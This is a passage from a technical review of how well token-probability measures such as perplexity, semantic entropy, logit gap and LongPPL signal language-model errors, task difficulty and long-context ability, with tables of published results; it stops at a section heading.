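The researchers score each uncertainty measure by how much average quality rises when a user discards the least certain outputs. A score of 0 means the measure ranks outputs no better than a random order, and 1 means it ranks them perfectly. On GSM8K, the length correction raised perplexity's score from 0.30 to 0.38 for Llama and from 0.25 to 0.36 for Gemma 2 9B. It hardly changed the score for total probability, which already ranked long solutions as uncertain. Part of perplexity's gain must come from length, because the researchers used labelled answers to estimate how quality falls in longer solutions.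 The correction for translation needed no labels. In Finnish–English translation by Llama, it raised total probability's score from 0.19 to 0.47 on one quality measure.

Another way to avoid dilution is to use the least certain token, as Nogueira and colleagues did with final answers in mathematics. *Confidence, Not Perplexity* (Parupudi, 2025) does the same for whole replies, with a score that also accounts for the alternatives to each token. A token with a probability of 0.4 contributes the same amount to perplexity whether the next most likely token has a probability of 0.39 or 0.1. Parupudi therefore multiplies the token's probability by the standard deviation of the three highest probabilities at that position, which is larger when one token is much more likely than the others.

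The lowest token score in a GPT-4o-mini reply averaged 0.188 on simple factual questions, 0.003 on requests for short explanations and 0.002 on open-ended questions. Difficulty alone may not explain the sharp drop after the first group. A longer reply has more tokens that could score low, and the lowest score may mark a choice between two equally good phrasings.

Length also affects the score when the researcher supplies the text. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Perplexity* that models appear to predict better as the evaluated segment gets longer.

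### Length bias in the grading

To compute the AUROC of an uncertainty score, researchers need to know which answers are right, and they usually use an automatic grader to judge them. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, show that the grader can also have a length bias.

A common grader, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the reply and the reference answer. Its F1 version combines the fraction of the reply that matches with the fraction of the reference that matches. If the reference is "Paris", the reply "Paris" scores 1. "The capital of France is Paris" matches the whole reference, but only one of the reply's six words matches, so it scores 0.29. At the common threshold of 0.5, the grader marks this correct reply as wrong. The model probably also gave the longer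 reply a lower total probability, so total probability appears to have predicted an error, although the reply was correct.

Santilli and colleagues prove that when the grader's mistakes are related to the uncertainty score, they systematically raise or lower the AUROC of particular methods. Unrelated mistakes add noise and can pull every result towards 0.5, but they don't favour any method.

They then compared eight uncertainty methods under seven graders, using four models and four sets of questions. The ranking of the methods changed with the grader, and total probability, perplexity and small classifiers trained to predict errors moved the most. They also tested the length of the reply as an uncertainty score. It was competitive with the uncertainty methods when the grader measured shared words or similarity between numerical representations of the texts, but came last when another language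 model judged the answers.

People who rated 450 of the answers agreed most with the language-model judges, so Santilli and colleagues recommend using such judges. They warn that using the same model to estimate uncertainty and judge correctness could introduce a new shared bias. The study covers questions with a single short answer, which is easier to grade than a summary or translation.

### One answer in several wordings

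Different phrasings of an answer share its probability. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition*. At the time, researchers often gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 multiple-choice tests by comparing the probabilities of the written-out options. In one question, a person wants to submerge himself in water, and the options for what he should use are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle".

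A model might give a probability of 0.40 to "bathtub", 0.30 to "a bathtub", 0.02 to "puddle" and 0.01 to "whirlpool bath". It then has at least a 71% chance of naming some kind of bath, but a multiple-choice test that lists "puddle" and "whirlpool bath" and not "bathtub" counts "puddle" as its answer. Holtzman and colleagues report that GPT-3, when asked for the most populous nation in North America, gave a higher probability to "USA" than to "Canada", but a lower one to "U.S. of A." than to "Canada". They also note that generic replies such as "I don't know" often have a high probability.

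Their correction divides the probability of each option after the question by its probability after a short neutral prompt, such as "the answer is":

score = P(option | question) / P(option | neutral prompt)

If "whirlpool bath" had a probability of 0.00001 after the neutral prompt and "puddle" had 0.0001, their scores would be 1,000 and 200, so "whirlpool bath" would rank higher. The ratio measures how much the question raises an option's probability, so it no longer penalizes a phrase just for being rare.

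The choice of scoring rule greatly changed measured ability. These are the percentages of questions that the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 answered correctly under three rules.

| Test | Total probability | Average log-probability | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
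| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

The corrected ratio did best on most of the paper's tests, but not all. The model and the questions stayed the same, so a difference of 25 percentage points on OpenBookQA came entirely from how the researchers turned probabilities into a choice.

Competition between phrasings can't always change that choice. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) compares the probability of all strings outside the listed options with the gap between the top two options. Suppose the two options have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.25, leaving 0.15 for everything else. Even if all 0.15 belonged to other phrasings of the second option, its total would be 0.40 and the first would still win. In the bath example, the gap is 0.01 and about 0.97 lies outside the list, so the ranking of the options is unreliable.

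Asking for a letter instead of a phrase removes most of the competition between different wordings of the same answer, which is one reason Kadavath and colleagues used lettered options in their calibration tests. A model may give a probability of 0.95 to a letter and 0.20 to a full sentence with the same content, so a threshold chosen for one format won't work for the other.

### Fluent text

Token probabilities also depend on how familiar the text is. Grammar, stock phrases (including those in refusals) and standard solution steps are easy to predict whether or not the claim they help express is true.

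In another experiment, Parupudi had GPT-4o-mini answer 99 creative prompts at temperatures of 0.1 and 1.1. The low-temperature answer had the lower perplexity every time. This is almost inevitable given how temperature works, and the experiment didn't measure which answers were better. It does show that anyone who ranks creative writing by low perplexity will nearly always pick the more predictable version. On Parupudi's own score, the high-temperature answer did better for 19% of the prompts.

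For reasoning, it matters whether a confidence score reflects how well the steps fit together. Developers sometimes sample several solutions and keep the one with the highest confidence. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, sampled ten solutions per question from each of three small open-weight models. They then selected one by average log-probability, by entropy or by self-certainty, which measures how far the model's token probabilities are from being equal.

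They then disrupted the reasoning before computing the scores. In some tests, they hid the earlier steps while the model scored each step. In others, they shuffled the steps, or had a model with only 0.5 billion parameters do the scoring. If the scores depended on the logic of a solution, selection should have become much worse. The table shows the percentage of answers selected by self-certainty that were right, averaged over the three models.

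| Test | Intact solutions | Shuffled steps | Small model as scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 65.5 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 38.4 | 38.1 | 37.7 |
| GSM8K | 90.3 | 87.9 | 88.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 52.6 | 52.2 | 51.3 |
| AR-LSAT (logic) | 46.1 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

Shuffling lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on average, and using the small scorer lowered it by 2.3. Kim and Kim conclude that such scores mainly reflect local fluency and familiar answer formats. The small drops fit that explanation, but they could also mean that selection by confidence gave little benefit to begin with. On GPQA-Diamond, picking one of Phi-3.5-mini's solutions at random gives 23.9% right answers and picking by confidence gives 24.9%, so disrupting the score can't lower accuracy much.

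The paper's figures are also inconsistent. In its other tables, the same models' accuracy on GSM8K is between 27% and 36%, and its text gives an average loss of under 1%. The evidence therefore suggests that the scores are largely insensitive to the order of the steps, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Kim and Kim also propose a score meant to isolate the links between steps by subtracting half the self-certainty computed with the question and earlier steps hidden. They describe it as more accurate than plain self-certainty, but in their table it does slightly worse on all five tests when the solutions are intact.

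Entropy also falls quickly after a model makes something up. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked the entropy of Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters through long factual answers. Entropy rose sharply at the first unsupported claim, then lost half of that rise in less than one token. The disagreement between each model's probabilities and those of a larger Qwen3 model took three to five tokens to halve. Because the next words follow easily from the invented detail, an average over the whole answer contains only a brief sign of the error. Where entropy rises also matters, because some types of token have high entropy even in correct answers.

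### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy is the entropy of the possible meanings of a model's output rather than its possible strings, so differences in wording don't count as uncertainty.

To estimate it, Farquhar and colleagues first sample ten answers to the same question at a temperature of 1. They then group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which another language model judges. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" meet this condition when the question asks for the capital of France. Finally, they add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to 1, and compute

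SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c), summed over every group of answers c

A simpler version replaces these probabilities with the share of the ten answers in each group. Suppose a model produces these answers to two questions.

| Ten sampled answers | Entropy over wordings | Entropy over meanings |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" 4 times, "It's Paris" 3 times, "The capital is Paris" twice, "Lyon" once | 1.28 | 0.33 |
| "Lyon" 4 times, "Paris" 3 times, "Lille" twice, "Nice" once | 1.28 | 1.28 |

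Semantic entropy, unlike entropy over wordings, can distinguish a model that nearly always names Paris from one that names four different cities. The full version of semantic entropy takes its probabilities from token sequences. Farquhar and colleagues average those log-probabilities over the tokens, and Santilli and colleagues warn that semantic entropy may inherit a length bias from them. The counting version avoids this problem because it doesn't use those probabilities, and it performed similarly to the full version in the 2024 tests.

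Those tests covered six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790. The average was 0.698 for P(True), which is the model's own judgement of its answer, 0.691 for the entropy of the wordings, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' internal activations.

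The result depends on how the method groups answers by meaning. When a model dated the launch of a British digital television service to "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the method put these in different groups, so the model looked uncertain. Two paragraphs rarely mean exactly the same thing, so Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. On 150 claims about 21 people, this detected errors better than asking the model whether each claim was true.

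Semantic entropy did much worse in a later test. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.595 for it, compared with 0.825 for a new detector that combines it with 30 other features. The new detector's developers made this comparison on their own benchmark, so it doesn't overturn the earlier average, but it does show that the 2024 figure doesn't necessarily hold for other models and questions.

### Errors that the model repeats

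Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to find confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from run to run. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may sometimes name the right protein variant and sometimes a similar wrong one. The researchers acknowledge that semantic entropy doesn't detect a false answer that the model has learned and gives every time, because all the samples fall into one group and the entropy is zero.

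In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) generated each model's most likely answer to a question and 15 random samples at a temperature of 0.5. If the most likely answer was wrong and all 16 answers had the same meaning, they called it a self-consistent error. They tested how well several methods separated right answers from self-consistent errors, and from errors where the answers varied in meaning. The table shows the range of AUROC across four models and two sets of questions.

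| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Classifier trained on internal activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy collapses on these errors largely because Tan and colleagues selected them for agreement between samples. Values below 0.5 mean that right answers tended to vary more than the repeated wrong ones. The results for token probability are more informative, because that method doesn't compare samples. A model that repeats an error usually gives it a high probability too, so switching from one measure to the other does little to help detect these errors.

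Self-consistent errors may also become a larger share of all errors as models improve. In Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer with size, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. The number of errors counted as self-consistent depends on how the answers are sampled. If a model gives a different answer 5% of the time, there is a 46% chance that 15 samples won't include it, and a temperature of 0.5 makes rare answers rarer.

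Other experiments found the same weakness. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), Llama 3 8B gave identical outputs in ten runs for about 12% of its false answers on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The paper proposes training the model to vary its answers more when it is uncertain. Chakrabarti found that semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first in a series. There were nearly four times as many follow-on claims as first ones, so the method gave a weaker signal for most of the errors.

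A second model can supply some of the missing information, because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read each answer and trained another classifier on that model's internal activations. Combining the two classifiers raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. The method needs labelled examples and both models' internal activations, which companies don't usually provide for models they serve online.

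## Hard questions and wrong answers are different targets

A confidence score can separate right answers from wrong ones in two ways. It can be higher on questions the model usually gets right, or higher for the right responses among several attempts at one question. An ordinary AUROC mixes the two, so a score with a high AUROC may still be useless for choosing between two responses to the same question.

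*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten responses to each. The model gets the first question right nine times and the second only once. Every response to the first question scores 1, and every response to the second scores 0. Across both questions, there are 100 pairs of one right and one wrong response. The right response scores higher in 81 pairs, the two tie in 18, and the wrong response scores higher in one, so the AUROC is 0.90. Within each question, however, all the scores tie and the AUROC is 0.50. A developer who used this score to choose among the ten responses to the second question would find the right one a tenth of the time, the same as picking at random.

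*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) expresses the pooled figure as a weighted average:

AUROC (pooled) = λ × AUROC (within questions) + (1 − λ) × AUROC (between questions)

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both responses answer the same question. In the example, 18 of the 100 pairs do, and the score ranks 81 of the other 82 correctly, which gives 0.18 × 0.50 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90.

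When researchers collect only one response per question, as they usually do, λ is zero and the pooled AUROC measures only how well the score ranks responses to different questions. As *It's the Problem, Not the Path* points out, differences in question difficulty alone could produce any such AUROC, however high. A score that depends only on the question has a within-question AUROC of exactly 0.50. One such score is P(IK), the prediction that Kadavath and colleagues trained models to make before answering. Semantic entropy has the same limit when researchers compute it once per question.

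A company that sends hard questions to a larger model needs a score that ranks questions by difficulty. A developer who samples ten solutions and keeps the most confident one needs a score that ranks responses to the same question, and so does anyone who trains a model by rewarding its more certain attempts at a problem. Someone deciding whether to trust a single reply can use both kinds of score.

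The accuracy of a method that uses a confidence score doesn't show how good the score is. Suppose four of five responses give the same wrong answer with a score of 1 each, and the fifth gives the right answer with a score of 2. The score ranks the right response above the wrong ones, but if a developer adds up the scores for each answer, the wrong answer wins by 4 to 2.

### Five models and four measures

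Zhou and colleagues measured both kinds of ranking on the same responses. They tested the open-weight reasoning models Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma 4-E4B and Gemma 4-26B. The questions were the 30 problems from AIME 2024, the 30 from AIME 2025 and the 198 multiple-choice science questions from GPQA-Diamond. Each model answered every question 512 times at a temperature of 0.6. When analyzing correctness, they left out most responses without a usable final answer.

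The researchers computed four measures of certainty at each token position and averaged each one over the whole response. If p₁ is the highest probability at a position and p₂₀ the twentieth highest, the measures are:

- Maximum log-probability: ln p₁
- Negative entropy: the sum of p ln p over the 20 most likely tokens
- Self-certainty: the average of −ln p over the same 20 tokens
- Logit gap: ln p₁ − ln p₂₀, which equals the difference between the two tokens' logits

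Maximum log-probability is the closest of the four to perplexity. It uses the most likely token at each position, and perplexity uses the token the model wrote, which is usually the same one. The logit gap also depends on how improbable the alternatives are. If the top token has a probability of 0.9, its log-probability is −0.11 however the remaining probability is split among the other tokens. The logit gap is 13.7 if the twentieth most likely token has a probability of one in a million, and 20.6 if it has a probability of one in a billion.

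For each question with both right and wrong responses, Zhou and colleagues computed the AUROC among those responses, then averaged over questions. To measure how well certainty ranks questions, they used a concordance index, or C-index, which has the same scale as AUROC. They took every pair of questions that the model answered correctly at different rates and counted how often the one with the higher rate also had the higher average certainty, with ties counting half. The table shows averages over the five models and three sets of questions.

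| Measure of certainty | Within-question AUROC | Cross-question C-index |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 0.615 | 0.740 |
| Self-certainty | 0.615 | 0.733 |
| Negative entropy | 0.532 | 0.664 |
| Maximum log-probability | 0.528 | 0.659 |

The cross-question figure was higher in all 60 combinations of model, question set and measure, but the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in only 34.

Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. For Gemma 4-E4B, maximum log-probability had a within-question AUROC of 0.667. For the other four models it was between 0.471 and 0.508, so choosing the response with the higher average log-probability would have been about as good as tossing a coin. For Qwen3-8B, the logit gap did much better than maximum log-probability, reaching 0.674 compared with 0.493. For GPT-OSS-20B, none of the four measures exceeded 0.53.

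### Checks on the comparison

Zhou and colleagues also computed the pooled AUROC that a more conventional study would report. For the logit gap, it was 0.799, which suggests a fairly good detector of wrong answers. But on average, 99.05% of the right–wrong pairs came from different questions. The right response had the higher score in 80.1% of those pairs, compared with 58.3% of pairs from the same question. (The 58.3% is lower than the 0.615 in the table because it gives more weight to questions with many right–wrong pairs.) For maximum log-probability, the pooled AUROC was 0.697 and the same-question figure was 0.507.

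The C-index uses scores averaged over hundreds of responses, which are less noisy than the single scores used within a question. This difference in noise doesn't explain the gap, because the gap remains in the pooled analysis, which compares single responses in both cases.

Part of the gap arises because the within-question AUROC requires both right and wrong responses, so it leaves out questions that a model always or never gets right. The C-index includes them, and these two extremes should be the easiest to tell apart. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the questions with mixed results, 865 of the 1,290 model-question pairs remained. The logit gap's C-index fell from 0.740 to 0.666, and the 95% interval for its advantage over the within-question AUROC included zero (−0.007 to 0.112). For maximum log-probability, the C-index fell from 0.659 to 0.606, but the interval stayed above zero (0.022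 to 0.135).

The general claim that certainty ranks questions better than responses is therefore less well supported for the logit gap than for log-probability. The restriction did not change the within-question figures, so the results for choosing between responses are still weak.

These results do not show that models lack information about which of their attempts are right. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tested the confidence that four models stated in words on nine benchmarks. Among questions with identical difficulty scores, stated confidence separated right from wrong attempts with an AUROC of 0.74. This control is looser than comparing responses to one question, because a model may find two questions with the same score unequally hard. Zhou and colleagues also used different models and tasks, so the two sets of figures can't show how much better stated confidence is.

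### What kind of token it is

Certainty varies partly with the type of text. Zhou and colleagues sorted tokens by the characters they contain and averaged the maximum log-probability for each type. The last column converts each average back into a probability.

| Type of token | Average maximum log-probability | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Words and parts of words | −0.264 | 0.77 |
| Formatting and punctuation | −0.112 | 0.89 |
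| Mathematical symbols | −0.078 | 0.93 |
| Digits | −0.022 | 0.98 |

Words had the lowest certainty of these four types for every model, question set and measure. A response can look more certain just because it contains more equations and less prose. Using these averages, a response with 90% word tokens and 10% digit tokens scores −0.24, while one with 60% and 40% scores −0.17, even though the certainty for each type of token is the same in both.

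A token's log-probability also depends on its position within a word. In words that the models split into two tokens, the first had an average maximum log-probability of −0.219 and the second −0.023, equivalent to probabilities of 0.80 and 0.98. The first token largely determines the word, so the second mostly completes its spelling. A text with many long or unusual words contains more of these easily predicted second tokens.

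Predictable tokens distort the average, but leaving them out didn't produce a strong signal of correctness. Dropping the later pieces of words and numbers raised the average within-question AUROC by only 0.001 to 0.003, depending on the measure. Dropping tokens with digits, along with a small group of unclassified ones, raised it by 0.005 to 0.008. Giving the four token types equal weight helped more with ranking questions, raising the logit gap's C-index for Qwen3-8B from 0.767 to 0.807, but it changed each model's within-question AUROC by less than 0.025.

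### Where in a response the information lies

Zhou and colleagues then computed the logit gap over different parts of each response.

| Part of the response | Within-question AUROC | Cross-question C-index |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 tokens | 0.500 | 0.723 |
| Last 1,000 tokens | 0.626 | 0.731 |
| Whole response | 0.615 | 0.740 |

The first 1,000 tokens rank questions by difficulty almost as well as the whole response, but they contain no usable information about which attempts will succeed. This is plausible because an attempt that fails after 8,000 tokens may begin much like one that succeeds. Some sign of difficulty appears even earlier, with the C-index already at 0.642 after 200 tokens.

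The information about correctness is concentrated near the end of the response. Scoring the last 5% gave an AUROC of 0.651, the highest average for any part. Scoring only the answer tokens gave 0.633, and scoring the last 1,000 tokens without the final answer gave 0.628, so the information isn't confined to the answer itself. All three figures are modest. The answer is largely settled by then, and Nogueira and colleagues found that certainty in the final answer approaches 1 even in many wrong solutions.

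Averaging maximum log-probability over the whole response worked worse than using only part of the response, both for identifying hard questions and for identifying wrong answers. Its C-index was 0.709 on the first 1,000 tokens and 0.659 on the whole response. Its within-question AUROC was 0.585 on the last 1,000 tokens and 0.528 on the whole response. Perplexity over a complete solution also averages over every token, so it probably loses information in the same way.

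The researchers used these findings to save computation. Their method samples responses until 32 have a confident opening, up to a limit of 256, and then gives more weight to votes from responses with a confident ending. It reached 79.54% accuracy, compared with 78.71% for a simple majority vote over 256 responses, and generated 82.4% fewer tokens. A simple majority vote over 32 responses, which uses no certainty score, reached 78.27% and generated 87.5% fewer tokens than the vote over 256.

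### Average log-probability as a measure of task difficulty

A researcher with an answer key can measure difficulty directly by running the model several times and counting its errors. A researcher without one might use average log-probability or the refusal rate instead. The C-index of 0.659 gives some support for using log-probability this way, but only for questions from the same test, with the same prompt and a similar kind of answer. Comparisons between different kinds of task don't hold these conditions constant.

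Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) made a comparison of this second kind in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. They tested AI agents (language models connected to software tools) in eight scientific domains. Some tasks, such as running a molecular simulation, followed a known procedure. Others, such as identifying an unknown compound from its spectra, required the agent to form and test hypotheses. For one of their three models, GPT-OSS-120B, they averaged the log-probability of the most likely token over everything the model wrote in each domain.

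The average log-probability was about −0.20 (perplexity 1.22) in the procedural domains and about −0.27 (perplexity 1.31) in two hypothesis-driven domains and in planning chemical syntheses. Ríos-García and colleagues interpret the lower average as greater uncertainty and link it to another experiment, in which they gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. One or two steps were enough to raise the success rate in a procedural domain. In the three domains with the lowest log-probabilities, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole run.

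Differences in the type of text alone could produce a gap of 0.07. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from the same family, had an average maximum log-probability of −0.43 on words and −0.05 on digits. At those values, switching 18% of a text's tokens from words to digits would raise the average by 0.07. Procedural tasks may well involve more numbers, file names and fixed commands, and Ríos-García and colleagues pool all these tokens with the agent's reasoning in their averages. Pooling also gives long runs more weight than short ones.

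The results support a narrower conclusion, that GPT-OSS-120B wrote somewhat less predictable text in domains where agents also tended to do worse. The evidence that these domains are harder is the agents' success rates. With one model and a handful of domains, the log-probabilities can't show that a lack of confidence caused the failures or explains why early hints didn't help. A more informative test would compare tasks that differ in difficulty but have nearly the same form.

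Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, ran a similar test. They used problem templates, in which the wording and solution steps stay fixed while names, numbers and objects change. In one template, the problem is to work out how long someone will take to peel and sauté a given quantity of food. They took 100 templates from each of three collections, covering school mathematics, finance and engineering, and generated 1,000 variations of each template. Seven models answered the mathematics and finance problems, and five of them also answered the engineering problems.

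Mondorf and colleagues wanted a score that predicts which variations a model will get wrong. For each template, they computed the AUROC, the chance that a wrongly answered variation had a higher difficulty score than a correctly answered one. They averaged these values over templates, giving more weight to templates with more pairs of right and wrong answers. If high perplexity indicated difficulty, its AUROC would be above 0.5. The table shows the results on the mathematics templates, with all scores computed from the models' responses.

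| Model | Perplexity | Entropy | Distance from correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.493 | 0.533 | 0.799 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.436 | 0.507 | 0.804 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.319 | 0.682 | 0.867 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.451 | 0.464 | 0.760 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.423 | 0.435 | 0.770 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.332 | 0.376 | 0.835 |
| Phi-4 | 0.283 | 0.503 | 0.911 |

Wrong responses tended to have lower perplexity than right ones for every model, so perplexity scored below 0.5, the level of chance, as a predictor of wrong answers. For Phi-4, the wrong response had the lower perplexity in about 72% of pairs of one wrong and one right response. On the finance and engineering templates, perplexity scored between 0.38 and 0.52. The perplexity of the problem text scored close to chance in most cases, at 0.49 to 0.54.

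The reason for the reversal is unclear. Length may contribute, since Vashurin and colleagues found that longer solutions to similar problems were more often wrong but had lower perplexity. The results for Llama 3.1 70B are especially odd. The models always wrote their most likely token, so entropy and perplexity should normally rise and fall together, but here entropy pointed in the expected direction and perplexity in the opposite one. So it would be unwise to treat low perplexity as a general sign of error.

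The last column shows the score that Mondorf and colleagues propose instead. It measures how far the model's internal activations are from those it produced while correctly solving other variations of the same template. This score predicts errors much better than perplexity, but unlike perplexity, it requires a set of up to 200 solutions already known to be correct.

The design separates difficulty from form more cleanly than a comparison between scientific domains does, but it addresses a narrower question. Each model answered each variation only once, so the results don't show whether the model usually gets a variation wrong or made an occasional slip. Every comparison also stays within one template, so perplexity might still rank the templates themselves by difficulty.

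## Perplexity over long texts and the LongPPL variant

A language model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. Developers usually train a model on short texts first and extend the window later, and many have reported low perplexity on long documents as evidence that the extension worked. But nearby words are enough to predict most of a long document, so a model can have low perplexity on one while ignoring nearly all of it.

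Suppose a 1,000-token passage near the end of a book contains ten tokens that depend on the first chapter, such as the name of a character who hasn't appeared since. One model gives each of these tokens a probability of 0.8. Another fails to use the first chapter and gives them 0.01. If both models have an average negative log-probability of 1.5 on the other 990 tokens, their perplexities are 4.42 and 4.62. The second model would match the first if it predicted those 990 tokens slightly better, with an average of 1.456 instead of 1.5.

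### Answer tokens and the rest

In *What Is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on LongEval, a retrieval test. The prompt is a long list of lines, each pairing a label with a number, and the model must return the number for one label. Most of the reference reply repeats the question's wording, and only the number at the end requires finding the right line. The researchers computed perplexity separately for the number and for the rest of the reply, with prompts of 2,000 to 28,000 tokens.

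| Model and prompt length | Accuracy | Perplexity of the number | Perplexity of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B, 2,000 tokens | 100% | 1.49 | 2.15 |
| Yi-6B, 28,000 tokens | 48% | 2.08 | 2.24 |
| CLEX-7B, 2,000 tokens | 82% | 1.31 | 2.22 |
| CLEX-7B, 28,000 tokens | 24% | 2.59 | 2.24 |

Both models lost more than half of their accuracy, while perplexity on the rest of the reply hardly moved.

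### How LongPPL selects tokens

Ordinary documents don't have marked answers, so Fang and colleagues use a second model, the evaluator, to find the tokens that depend on distant text, which they call key tokens. Their measure, LongPPL, is perplexity computed only on these tokens.

The evaluator computes the probability of each token in the document twice, first with all the preceding text and then with only the last K tokens. In the main experiments, K is 4,096. The difference between the two log-probabilities is the long-short difference, or LSD:

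LSD = ln P(token | all preceding text) − ln P(token | last K tokens)

The first term on its own is the long-context likelihood, or LCL:

LCL = ln P(token | all preceding text)

In an example from the paper, a story introduces Sarah's dog Buddy and ends, much later, with the sentence "Sarah feels happy to play with Buddy." If the evaluator assigns the final "Buddy" a probability of 0.8 given the whole story and 0.1 given only the ending, the LSD is ln 0.8 − ln 0.1 = 2.08 and the LCL is ln 0.8 = −0.22. If both probabilities for "play" are 0.6, its LSD is 0.

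A token counts as a key token if its LSD is above 2 and its LCL is above −2. The first threshold requires distant text to make the token at least 7.4 times as likely. A token that already has a probability of 0.135 or more from the last K tokens cannot qualify, because its probability would have to exceed 1. The second threshold requires the evaluator to give the token a probability above 0.135 given the full context. This removes tokens that remain hard to predict even then, such as one whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. On LongEval, where the right classification is known, the LSD alone separated the number from the rest of the reply with 85.6% accuracy, and the two criteria together reached 98.2%.

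The model under test comes in only at the last step. It reads the full document, and LongPPL is its perplexity over the m key tokens:

LongPPL = exp(−Σ ln P(key token | all preceding text) / m)

In GovReport, a collection of long US government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens had an LSD above 2. LongPPL therefore excludes more than 90% of the tokens that ordinary perplexity averages over.

### Why the evaluator must be a separate model

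Fang and colleagues also let each model choose its own key tokens. Seven of the nine models then had a LongPPL between 1.64 and 1.68, and the other two scored 1.75 and 1.92. Mistral-7B and CLEX-7B both scored 1.68, although they had scored 2.68 and 3.70 when a separate evaluator chose the key tokens.

The second threshold probably explains the failure. A model that can't retrieve a distant fact gives the token a low probability even with the full text, so the threshold excludes that token when the model selects its own key tokens. For example, 100 tokens might depend on distant text, with one model retrieving 90 of them and another only 10. Both models give a probability of 0.6 to each token they retrieve and 0.01 to each one they miss. If each model selects its own key tokens, both have a LongPPL of 1.67. If a separate evaluator selects all 100, the first model has a LongPPL of 2.5 and the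 second 66.

The evaluator therefore has to be good at using long contexts, but it doesn't have to be large. Fang and colleagues mainly used Qwen2-72B-Instruct, and Llama 3.1 8B worked about as well. With Llama 3.1 8B as the evaluator, computing LongPPL for Mistral-7B took 11.3 seconds per document, compared with 2.8 seconds for ordinary perplexity. A developer who tests many models on the same documents needs to find the key tokens only once.

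### Agreement with long-context benchmarks

To test LongPPL, Fang and colleagues computed it for nine models on 50 government reports of up to 32,000 tokens. They compared the results with the models' scores on LongEval, LongBench (which includes question answering and summarisation over long documents) and RULER (a set of artificial retrieval tasks). A good measure should have a correlation close to −1 with these scores, since lower perplexity should go with higher scores.

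| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | −0.18 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| LongPPL, evaluator Qwen2-72B-Instruct | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |
| LongPPL, evaluator Llama 3.1 8B | −0.96 | −0.89 | −0.90 |
| LongPPL, evaluator Mistral Large 2 | −0.79 | −0.91 | −0.96 |

Elsewhere the paper gives a correlation of −0.11 between perplexity and LongBench scores, which doesn't change the conclusion. CLEX-7B had the second-lowest perplexity of the nine models but the highest LongPPL under the main evaluator.

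The choice of thresholds made little difference, but the second criterion was essential. Without it, the correlations were between −0.34 and 0.11. On LongBench, a version that kept every token but gave more weight to those with a large LSD reached only −0.43, and a simpler rule that counted phrases repeated from earlier in the document reached only −0.41.

Perplexity may have failed in this comparison partly because the nine models come from several families with different vocabularies, which is unrelated to long contexts. A model with a larger vocabulary splits the same report into fewer, longer tokens. Each token is harder to predict, so the model's perplexity per token tends to be higher even if it predicts the whole report equally well. Nine models are also a small sample.

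In a training experiment, the same researchers extended the context window of Llama 2 7B on a collection of books, once with ordinary log loss and once with up to five times as much weight on tokens that distant text made easier to predict. After 100 steps, LongEval accuracy was 24% with the ordinary loss and 46% with the weighted one. The gains on LongBench were much smaller, at 0.6 points after the same number of steps. Still, changing the weight of these tokens changed how well the model handled long texts, which a correlation between nine models can't show.

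### Later tests

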